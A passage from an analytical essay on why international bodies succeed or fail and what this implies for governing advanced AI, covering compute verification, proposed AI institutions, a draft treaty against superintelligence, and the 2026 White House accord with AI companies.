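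Poor records may explain part of the finding on staff. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the organisations, and most of those with missing numbers had ended. Where they found no sign of a sizeable secretariat, they classed the secretariat as small. If some of the organisations that ended had large secretariats that nobody recorded, the real advantage of size is smaller than they found.

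Size does not guarantee survival. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 large organizations that have died since 1815. Debre and Dijkstra found that wars between members and shrinking economies had no clear effect on survival, but *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up study, treats outside shocks as a leading cause of death.

International organisations seldom die because a single member leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that they are more likely to die when a larger share of members leaves. When the most powerful country in a region left, the organisation was more likely to survive, often because the remaining members reformed it to win that country back. This suggests that the American withdrawal need not destroy the IPCC, though a finding about regional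 powers may not apply to a global power.

Survival is a poor measure of how well an impartial body works, so researchers need to measure performance. The ozone treaty has only a small secretariat, yet it has nearly eliminated the substances it covers. The Biological Weapons Convention, with about four staff, has lasted for more than fifty years, but the largest germ weapons programme in history ran while it was in force.

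### Lall's study of 54 institutions

The most relevant attempt to answer this question is Lall's *Making International Institutions Work* (2023). Lall collected ratings of 54 institutions from 2008 to 2018 by the aid agencies of Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden and by a network of 18 donor governments. The raters considered results, financial management, strategy and the use of information. Some consulted governments, charities and businesses in poorer countries as well as their own diplomats. The ratings provided 293 observations, each covering one institution in one year.

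Institutions that look alike can get very different ratings. Three food agencies based in Rome have nearly the same members and similar governing boards, but the UN's agricultural fund ranked 9th, the World Food Programme 11th and the Food and Agriculture Organization 44th. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, the only part of the ten cases that appears in Lall's sample, ranked 8th.

Lall argues that governments create an institution hoping to solve a shared problem, but once it exists, each has reasons to bend it towards its own interests. Lall calls this the "Jekyll and Hyde" problem. The usual remedy is to write the institution's independence into its rules, but powerful governments can break those rules because no higher authority can enforce them.

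To test this, Lall measured formal independence, which is set by the written rules, separately from de facto autonomy, which is what staff have in practice. The measure of de facto autonomy relied partly on a survey of senior officials. Both measures cover the staff's ability to propose policies and budgets, avoid a government's veto, and get money from sources other than governments. The two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Almost half the institutions had at least one governing body that was supposed to vote by majority but decided by consensus.

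Only de facto autonomy was associated with good performance. An increase of one standard deviation in de facto autonomy would move an institution from the middle of the ratings to the 74th percentile, while the same increase in formal independence would move it only to the 52nd. Success may also protect autonomy, because governments have more to lose by interfering with an institution that works. When Lall used a statistical method that allows for influence in both directions, autonomy still had an effect on performance, and that effect was more consistent than the effect of performance on autonomy.

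Lall traces de facto autonomy to two sources. The first is working partnerships with charities, companies, researchers and other international bodies, which gain a stake in the institution and defend it against governments. The second is work that governments find hard to monitor, such as running field operations, designing detailed policies and distributing money. For example, an official in a distant capital can't easily check whether an aid programme chose the right villages.

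José Bustani's removal from the OPCW fits the theory closely, since his fixed term did not protect him once the United States had the votes to dismiss him. The ozone treaty also fits, because its technical committees include engineers from chemical companies, some of which profit from the replacements for ozone-depleting substances. UNSCOM had partners too, but they were governments with intelligence agencies, and they compromised its independence instead of protecting it.

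The theory is harder to apply to inspectors. In Lall's data, institutions that help governments reach agreements had significantly less autonomy, and those that monitor compliance probably did too. The bodies in the table mainly do these two things. An inspectorate also cannot simply make its work harder to watch, because that would give the inspected government even more reason to suspect bias. Lall argues that autonomous institutions can also be accountable, since they more often have independent evaluators and complaint procedures. But these mainly serve people outside government, and would do little to reassure an inspected government such as Iran's.

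The sample is also limited to institutions that rich countries fund, many of them in aid and development, and it includes no weapons inspectorate. The ratings come from donors, who may prefer institutions that work the way donors do. Officials may also report more freedom at an institution that is already doing well. Lall's main result is still convincing for aid agencies, and Bustani's case suggests that formal protection is just as weak elsewhere.

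### Whether great powers obey only when it suits them

Realists, a school of political scientists that includes John Mearsheimer, would say that design matters little, because powerful states create institutions to serve their own interests and ignore any that do not. If so, a body should succeed where the great powers want what it offers and fail where any of them strongly objects, whatever its rules.

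In much of the record, powerful states supported impartial bodies when doing so served their interests. The United States backed the ozone treaty, from which it expected large gains, but ignored the UN weapons inspectors' findings on Iraq. Russia turned against the joint investigation in Syria once the investigators blamed its ally, the Syrian government.

But the same powers sometimes got different results under different rules. Russia could end the investigation in the Security Council but not at the OPCW, and countries agreed to cut HFCs under the ozone treaty after making little progress under a climate treaty. The three food agencies in Rome are also hard for realists to explain, since the same great powers belong to all three.

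A realist can answer that naming Syria as the culprit did not disarm it, and that governments' interests in HFCs had changed by the time they agreed. Both answers have some force, but realism becomes impossible to disprove if its supporters infer what a country wanted from what it did. China closed its illegal foam factories after scientists exposed them. A realist can say that closing them suited China, but China had not done so before the exposure.

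The evidence supports a narrower version of realism. Great powers can usually stop a body from punishing them, but they can't always stop it from finding things out. A body's design has more influence over what it finds than over whether it can punish.

### Whether staff routines or easy promises explain the results

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, whose work Lall summarises, argue that organisations fail because their own staff come to treat rules as ends in themselves, ignore local conditions and drift from the mission. If this were the main problem, bodies that gave their staff more freedom would perform worse, and those with hardly any staff would avoid it.

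Nuclear inspectors followed such a routine in Iraq, where they kept checking the country's declared uranium and missed its secret programme. The OPCW's managers also weakened their own case on Douma by leaving out an engineer's dissenting analysis.

Routines explain particular mistakes well, but they don't explain why whole bodies fail. Governments had written the rules that kept the inspectors to declared material, and the agency improved its methods within a year or so of the discovery. The autonomous weapons talks and the biological treaty have failed with hardly any staff to blame. Lall's figures also support this view, since freer staff did better on average.

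Another explanation is that governments mostly sign agreements that require what they would have done anyway. Gray cites the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom among those who make this argument. If they are right, countries will keep undemanding promises and avoid or abandon demanding ones, so a good record of compliance may be little evidence that a treaty changed what governments did.

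The bans on blinding lasers and landmines fit this pattern. Many of the governments that accepted them did not expect to need these weapons, and five left the landmine treaty when they decided they needed landmines.

The Biological Weapons Convention only partly fits this pattern, because it seemed to demand little and the Soviet Union violated it anyway. The Montreal Protocol is a clearer exception, because richer countries promised to cut CFCs before industry could replace them in refrigerators.

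The ozone case also suggests a way around the problem, which is to start with an undemanding treaty that can be tightened later. The first commitment was modest enough for governments to sign, and the voting rule and trade restrictions then made it possible to demand more. Aviation standards work similarly. Countries that joined in 1944 accepted a procedure for making rules, and the thousands of pages of rules came later.

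### When a dispute is about values

The last rival explanation is that some questions have no impartial answer. An expert can be impartial about how much uranium a plant holds because the amount does not depend on what anyone wants. But people who agree on every fact may still disagree about what to do because they care about different things, and any recommendation the expert then makes will favour somebody's values.

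Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autonomous weapon would save the lives of 10 soldiers in a war and kill 4 more civilians. If *w* is how many soldiers' lives one counts as equal to one civilian's, the weapon does more good than harm only if

*10 > 4w*, or *w < 2.5*.

Engineers and doctors can estimate the 10 and the 4, but nobody can measure *w*. Someone who believes that a machine must never decide to kill a person would reject the calculation altogether.

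Values enter findings of fact as well, through the standard of proof. Suppose the evidence gives a probability *p* that a country broke a treaty. Let *F* be the harm of a false accusation and *M* the harm of missing a real violation. Staying silent costs *pM* on average and accusing costs *(1 − p)F*, so accusing is better if

*p > F ÷ (F + M)*.

A body that considers a false accusation and a missed violation equally bad should accuse when the probability of a violation is above 50%. If it considers a false accusation nine times worse, it should wait for 90%. The OPCW's "reasonable grounds" standard and a criminal court's higher one weigh these errors differently, and chemical evidence can't determine which weighting is right.

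If values were the main obstacle, bodies would settle factual disputes fairly easily and get stuck on moral ones. Google's ethics council fits this pattern, since technical knowledge would not have answered employees' objections to one member's views. The autonomous weapons talks fit in part, because delegates disagree about how much control a human must keep, which is partly a moral question. But Russia and the United States also want to keep a military advantage.

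Governments can fight over questions of fact when the answer matters to them, as they did for years over whether a helicopter dropped two gas cylinders on Douma. They can also fail to cooperate when they state the same goal. In 1946, the Soviet Union and the United States both said they wanted to prevent atomic war, but neither would act first because it didn't trust the other to follow.

The argument shows that some questions have no neutral answer, but a body can be impartial without being neutral. A judge can impartially apply a law that is full of moral choices, provided that someone else with the authority to make those choices has made them. Meta's Oversight Board makes value judgments when it decides whether posts may stay up, and Meta has carried out its rulings.

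When parties cannot agree on the rules, they may still agree on a procedure for setting them. The ozone treaty's voting rule, which requires separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries, is fair to both groups without assuming that either has the right priorities. Such a procedure only works if the losing side would rather accept defeat than leave, so what a party would lose by leaving matters here too.

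### Weak bodies for hard problems

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because governments design the bodies and are likely to design weak ones where they disagree most. They gave the biological weapons treaty no inspectors and every member of the autonomous weapons talks a veto because some of them did not want to be bound. The same reluctance would have made success difficult under any rules, so the weak design may not be what caused the failure.

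An invented example shows how misleading this can be. There are 100 easy problems, 80% of which get solved no matter which body is in charge, and 100 hard problems, 20% of which get solved no matter which body is in charge. Governments create strong bodies for 80 of the easy problems and 20 of the hard ones.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bodies | 64 of 80 solved | 4 of 20 solved | 68% |
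| Weak bodies | 16 of 20 solved | 16 of 80 solved | 32% |

Strong bodies seem more than twice as successful, although in this example design makes no difference at all.

The statistical studies only partly separate the effects of an institution's features from the effects of governments' support for it. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that organisations may be strong because major powers invest in them, and do not try to settle the question. Lall accounts for differences in how an institution's members vote at the UN, but countries that usually vote together may still disagree about the issues the institution handles. The treaty review does not establish whether penalties make governments comply or whether governments accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

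The bias could also run the other way. Gray notes a theory that governments with conflicting interests should give an organisation more autonomy because they need it more. If they also reserve penalties for agreements that are tempting to break, enforcement works better than the averages suggest. Gray also doubts that governments often create organisations to fail, since creating nothing would save them the rent and salaries. That is plausible for a trade bloc with offices and staff, but less so for a series of talks, which costs little and lets a government look cooperative while giving up nothing.

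The best way to separate the effect of a body's design from that of the problem it faces is to find cases where one changed and the other stayed roughly the same. Members of the ozone treaty took much longer to phase out methyl bromide than CFCs, and ICAO has had less success with airlines' carbon emissions than with their safety. In both comparisons the design was similar and the body did worse on the harder problem, so the sceptics are right that the problem matters a great deal.

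Design matters too, as the moves from the Security Council to the OPCW and from the climate treaty to the ozone treaty suggest. The clearest evidence on penalties comes from aviation. Thailand had belonged to ICAO for decades, but it replaced its lax regulator only after other countries began to restrict its flights. Neither the treaty nor the problem had changed, so Thailand's reluctance to join a strict system cannot explain the change. But the governments that imposed the restrictions lost little by doing so, and they would lose far more by punishing a nuclear power or a major trading partner.

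## What the record implies for a body that governs advanced AI

The United States and China lead the development of advanced AI, and other countries would find it hard to punish either one. Any body that governed AI would face that difficulty from the start. The technology would also add some difficulties and remove a few that earlier bodies faced.

### What carries over from earlier technologies

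People most often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many of them point to the same differences: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies build it, it changes faster than governments can respond, and no AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima has persuaded everyone of the danger. Most of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" therefore stress the limits of the idea. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

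AI is easy to copy, and for an inspector this is its most awkward difference from uranium. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inspector can seal a container of uranium and see later whether anyone has opened it, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so examining it won't show that a copy was made.

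Training a large model is easier to watch because it needs a lot of equipment, including chips that only a few companies make. A run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s, a common Nvidia chip, would occupy about 26,000 of them for 90 days at half their top speed and use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes.

This advantage shrinks with time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 26,000 chips today would take about 320 after four years, and fewer if chips had become faster.

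The cost of building AI matters because cheap and expensive technologies have been governed differently. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. If AI turns out to pose little danger, Vermeer would leave most rules to the private sector, as happened with the internet. International control like that used for nuclear technology might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track.

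The history of encryption suggests that AI that is dangerous but cheap would be hard to control. The US government tried to restrict exports of encryption software but could not stop free versions from spreading. Efforts to control genetic engineering went somewhat better. In the 1970s researchers paused some experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, but they were a small group with similar views of the risk. A much larger field found it harder to agree on editing human embryos, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in violation of his country's rules. Vermeer notes that many signatories of a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI research ignored it themselves.

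An AI ability that is expensive at first may become cheap within a few years. Controlling chips can therefore delay its spread and give governments time to prepare, but cannot prevent it indefinitely unless researchers also stop finding better methods.

### What outsiders can check

Verification proposals now concentrate on chips, because software is so hard to monitor. One study that Hatz reviewed, by Baker, even concludes that checking limits on AI could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, provided that governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. For now, outsiders' ability to check is uneven:

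| What outsiders want to know | How well they can check it |
|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Fairly well, from satellite images and electricity use |
| How many AI chips a country has | Partly; few factories make them, but large numbers are already in use and smugglers move some |
| Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Only with access to the site, and the methods are still immature |
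| What a model can do | Partly, by testing it, if the developer allows this; tests can miss abilities |
| Whether someone has copied a model | Hardly at all |
| Whether researchers have found a cheaper way to train | Hardly at all, except through interviews and informants |

No treaty requires any of these checks, so nobody knows how well they would work on a government determined to cheat. Inspectors who saw how a company trains its models could learn its secrets, and the United States opposed inspections of biological laboratories partly because of a similar risk. Engineers hope to build chips that report only what kind of work they are doing, but an owner with physical access to a chip may be able to tamper with it.

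Inspections would be easier to introduce in small steps for AI than for atomic energy in 1946, when a survey of uranium mines was hard to divide up. Each side could open one data centre to inspectors in exchange for access to one of the other's, then repeat the trade, so neither would have to take a large risk first. Listing the biggest sites would reveal little, because they are already visible from space.

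### Proposals for new institutions

In 2023, Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions. One of them, a Commission on Frontier AI, would bring governments and experts to a shared view of the risks, work that the UN's AI panel has since begun. They expected politics and a lack of research to make the commission's work difficult, and thought less formal panels might keep up with the technology better.

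The Advanced AI Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues propose would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance, so that governments would have less reason to undercut each other's rules. It would have trouble deciding which systems to cover, because billions of people use AI and the most advanced model of one year is widely available the next. Getting countries to participate would also be a problem, but Ho and colleagues find some encouragement in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering that many non-members also follow.

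A Frontier AI Collaborative would offer countries access to advanced AI as an incentive to join. But it is hard to share the benefits of a general-purpose system without also sharing its dangerous abilities. The last of the four, an AI Safety Project, would bring researchers together to make AI safer. It has the least need to be impartial because it would not judge anyone. But it might fail to get access to companies' models, or draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them most.

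Robert Trager, a co-author of that paper, and other colleagues proposed in the same year that an international body certify countries instead of companies. The body would check whether each country's own regulator enforced agreed standards. Members would neither import AI products from countries that failed nor sell them AI chips. The plan resembles the aviation system and is meant to prevent neglect, since members would already have written the consequences of a bad audit into their laws. A small staff could also audit a few dozen regulators much more easily than thousands of models.

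Border controls are harder to apply to AI than to aviation. A foreign aircraft has to land where officials can inspect it, but an AI service arrives over the internet, and a manufacturer can use AI to design a product without leaving any trace in it. Trade restrictions also need enough countries to take part, as the ozone treaty showed. If the United States stayed out, the member countries would be threatening to cut themselves off from many of the best models and most of the best chips.

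Another approach is to accept several overlapping bodies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects this and gives three reasons to prefer it to a single agency: different tasks need different skills, each body can have the members it needs, and some can start work without a treaty. A single veto or failed negotiation would not stop everything. A second forum helped in Syria, where the OPCW took over attributing chemical attacks after Russia had blocked that work in the Security Council.

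The Carnegie Endowment also notes that overlapping bodies may duplicate work or leave gaps, and that governments can take each issue to whichever forum favours them. The idea of overlapping bodies is partly a forecast of what will happen if nobody agrees on anything better, rather than a design.

### The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is also the most drastic. It is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders believe that superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) would cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like present methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Running at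 full speed, 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level, but only about a week to reach the supervised one. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train.

The limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as much computation as it allows. A training run at the limit would need only about 260 chips for 90 days and would use no more power than a few hundred homes, so satellites would probably miss it. The treaty therefore relies on tracking chips from the factory, interviewing researchers and offering asylum to informants. Interviews are more practical than they sound because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them, by the draft's estimate.

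Under the draft treaty, a council would govern by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. If the council approved an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the chemical weapons treaty but reverse its rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Either the United States or China could therefore block an inspection alone, even of its own sites.

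The draft makes up for this by letting members act on their own. Both powers would use their own intelligence services to monitor each other, and the treaty's technical staff would have to share all their findings with both. Any member with credible evidence of a dangerous project could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb it, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review such attacks afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

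Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. Those strikes weaken the case for combining inspections with attacks, because the IAEA lost access to the bombed sites as a result. Iran's fear that inspections help its enemies choose targets would be justified under this treaty, since the inspectors would pass their findings to the two governments most able to attack.

The draft addresses cheating by outsiders, which most proposals leave vague. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They admit that governments do not yet want such a treaty and suggest starting with exchanges of information.

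### Design features, one at a time

*International AI Institutions* counts 49 proposals for new AI bodies but leaves open basic questions such as how members should vote. Earlier bodies offer evidence on voting and several other choices.

A body can separate finding facts from deciding what to do about them. IAEA inspectors could report in 2003 that they had found no revived nuclear programme in Iraq partly because they did not have to decide whether to go to war. But those who decide may ignore the facts, as the United States did then. The inspected country may also refuse to believe the two are separate, as Iran does. The UN's AI panel can already find facts, but no one has the job of acting on them.

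Majority voting would keep an AI body from stalling as the autonomous weapons talks have. Wasil and colleagues describe a similar problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where governments coordinate export controls by consensus. Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists since invading Ukraine, so other countries have had to write their own controls. But powerful countries may refuse to join a body that can outvote them. A rich member can also assemble a majority for a bad purpose, as the United States did against José Bustani.

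The ozone treaty's compromise, which required separate majorities from two groups of countries, would need adapting. If one group consisted only of the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would again have a veto. The group would have to include others with some leverage, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which make chips or the machines that produce them.

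Penalties can also apply automatically unless members vote to stop them, as in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If one party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. Russia and China opposed the sanctions but could not veto their return, and only 4 of the Council's 15 members voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned in September, but they did not get inspectors into the bombed sites, and Russia and China called them void. Automatic penalties can therefore get around a veto, but countries that oppose them can still refuse to apply them.

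Secure funding would protect a body from members who withhold their dues. The draft treaty would leave the body exposed, because only council members would pay and either of the first two members could cripple it by stopping. One alternative is a levy on chips. If yearly sales were $400 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $400 million, somewhat less than the IAEA's regular budget. But the body would lose income whenever it restricted chips, which might make it reluctant to do so.

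Protecting staff from dismissal by a single member would address what happened to Bustani. The draft treaty partly does this, because both the United States and China would have to agree to recall its director. Either could still refuse the director a second four-year term, so one longer term would be better. There must still be a way to remove a corrupt or incompetent director, and the tribunal in Bustani's case suggested a hearing before an independent body. Lall found that formal independence had little effect on performance, which is a reason not to expect much from such rules alone. Wasil and colleagues suggest that good engineers may prefer to join a body that does inspiring work of its own, much as the atomic planners argued in 1946.

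Treaties that reserve benefits for members have a good record. The ozone treaty offered money and trade, and Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA and the OPCW help members with peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry. AI models make a poor reward because a member can copy them and leave. Access to chips or to models that run on someone else's computers is better, since the provider can cut it off. But such access would attract countries without an AI industry, which are not the ones that most need restraining. Shutting out poor countries that fail to meet the standards would also widen the gap between rich and poor countries that many of them complain about.

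Any limit based on computation needs regular revision. If methods improve threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today, which the draft treaty bans, will take 10²² in a little over four years, at the edge of the range the treaty leaves unsupervised. Scheduled reviews would let members lower the limit, and in an emergency the treaty's director could change it immediately, for up to 30 days without the council's approval. But every review gives opponents a chance to weaken the rules, and a review by consensus may leave an outdated limit in place. Members could keep the limit from becoming outdated by having it fall by a fixed amount each year unless they vote to keep it.

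### A suspected secret training run

An invented case shows how much these rules matter. A company, with its government's knowledge, begins an undeclared 90-day training run on 26,000 chips. On day 30, another country reports unusual heat and power use at the site. The company's government replies that the company is only using the chips to serve customers.

Suppose one council decides by consensus under the draft treaty's procedures, and its members include the country hosting an inspection or a close ally. Suppose another has 41 members and default rules. Under those rules, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 members, or three-quarters, vote to stop it within 12 hours. If the host refuses entry, members stop selling it AI chips ten days later unless two-thirds vote otherwise.

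| Day | Consensus council | Council with default rules |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The complaint arrives | The complaint arrives |
| 31 | | Nobody can muster 31 votes to stop the inspection |
| 32 | The host acknowledges the complaint | Inspectors enter, or the host refuses |
| 35 | The host gives its explanation | |
| 36 | One member vetoes an inspection | |
| 42 | | If the host refused, chip sales stop |
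| 90 | The run ends | The run ends, if the host accepts the cost |

Under the consensus council, the accusing country must either drop the matter or act alone. The default rules penalize refusal when the run still has 48 days left, but they do not stop the run, because the host already has the chips. The host will give way only if it values future chips more than this one model. Once the run is over, the company can copy and hide the model, so a late inspection may find nothing useful.

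Default penalties also risk punishing the innocent. Suppose that 5 of the world's 1,000 large data centres hide a forbidden run, and that monitoring flags 90% of those and 2% of the honest ones. There will be about 20 false alarms and 4 or 5 real ones, so fewer than one in five suspected sites is guilty. A penalty for arousing suspicion would mostly hit honest countries. Penalising only a refusal to admit inspectors is much fairer, because an honest host can then clear itself within days, although it risks exposing some secrets by letting them in.

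Even good rules can go unused, as with the OPCW's challenge inspections, which no member state has ever requested. An AI body could avoid this problem by letting its staff choose some sites at random, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

Which country is the host matters more than any of this. A chip embargo would hurt a country that depends on imported chips much more than it would hurt the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, or China, which makes a growing number of its own. Neither of these two is likely to join a council that could order inspections on its soil without its consent. The default rules would therefore work best on medium-sized countries. This would still have some value, since developers may otherwise move to wherever the rules are weakest, but it would repeat the inequality that Iran and others resent in the nuclear system.

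### What governments are doing now

The United States has opposed UN bodies on AI and voted against appointing the members of the scientific panel. China supports a larger role for the UN while building its own World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led report with foreign contributors, proposes a system centred on the UN and criticises countries that seek an advantage through export controls. Both positions probably reflect self-interest. The United States has most of the world's computing power and little need for other countries' permission, while China can expect many developing countries to support it at the UN.

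The UN's role will also depend on who succeeds Guterres, who is stepping down after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice critical. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate.

The American alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general). Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as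 "police yourselves".

On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Standards for their internal controls and reviews by their boards are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), so the auditors will start before the standards they might be expected to apply are ready.

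The companies will also hire the auditors, and presumably pay them. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and there is good evidence that this affects audits. A 2013 study by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues covered several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

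The White House could copy this fairly cheaply by collecting fees from all six companies and assigning auditors from an approved list. That would remove the companies' influence over the auditors but not the government's. A government that wants to win a race with China may also prefer favorable audits. Publishing the audits, with trade secrets removed, would help with both problems.

The accord's two strengths are that most of the leading Western developers have signed it and that its auditors should get the kind of access international inspectors often lack. The White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. As it stands, a company that broke its promises would face no set penalty. The accord also does not cover Chinese developers, so it cannot reassure American companies that their Chinese rivals are being equally careful.

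### Whether it is too early or too late

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that countries will rarely agree on meaningful rules before advanced AI has caused serious trouble. The United States wants little from other countries on AI, and those that depend on American chips will be wary of following China. Smaller powers lack both the leverage and the expertise to constrain the United States and China. Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and each will change its mind while negotiations drag on. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer products and nearly collapsed once politicians realised how much was at stake.

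Leicht expects narrow agreements to follow a crisis, such as a major cyberattack or an arms race that becomes too expensive. The 1922 naval treaty followed that pattern, because Britain could no longer afford to keep building battleships and the United States had little need for more. Leicht therefore advises experts to prepare short, modular texts that leaders could adopt at a late-night summit.

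Events in 2026 mostly support this view. After the Hugging Face incident that summer, Guterres called for international talks, but the United States settled for a voluntary accord with its own companies. The incident also suggests that a small shock may not be enough. China's organisation has attracted more members than one might expect from Leicht's argument, although joining commits them to very little so far.

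The argument is weaker as a reason to stop building institutions. One of Leicht's best examples of a successful reactive agreement, the 2015 deal with Iran, relied on inspectors from the IAEA, which was then 58 years old and already knew Iran's plants well. Diplomats can write an agreement in a night, but training inspectors and testing equipment take longer. Waiting is also riskier with AI than it was with battleships, because the number of untracked chips grows every year, and once a dangerous model has spread, governments can't use a treaty to recall the copies. Governments could begin the slow work now, such as developing verification methods and training staff, without first agreeing on any limits.

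### Whether a strong body could be seized or abused

Most of these proposals assume that a stronger AI body would be better. But a body that could decide who may build advanced AI would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to control the technology. A government might gradually take it over through appointments, or use its rules as an excuse for repression at home. The draft treaty would let officials track researchers' jobs and forbid them to publish or teach certain work. An authoritarian government could easily use these powers against scientists it disliked for other reasons.

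Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the present course is worse. They write that if a company builds superintelligence and manages to control it, perhaps one to ten people could hold unrivalled power. They propose to limit abuse through shared control, narrow powers and openness. This is a good answer for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt that it is near would be accepting a definite loss of freedom to prevent a danger they consider unlikely.

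The risk also depends on what the body can do. A body that can only forbid training might play favourites or hold back useful research, but whoever captured it would not get a powerful AI. A body that owned leading models, as the Frontier AI Collaborative might, would be much more tempting to capture. The atomic planners wanted to protect against seizure by spreading plants among rival countries. That would not work for AI, because one captured data centre could contain a complete copy of the model. This is a strong reason not to let an international body own the most capable systems.

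Another weakness of the draft treaty's council is that its consensus rule protects the United States and China from each other but leaves other countries exposed if the two act together. They could keep the limits tight for everyone while using the models they already had, which would preserve their lead over Europe, India and the rest. Hatz reports a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, that rivals will not accept a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Adding countries to the council would reduce this danger, but each would have a veto under the consensus rule.
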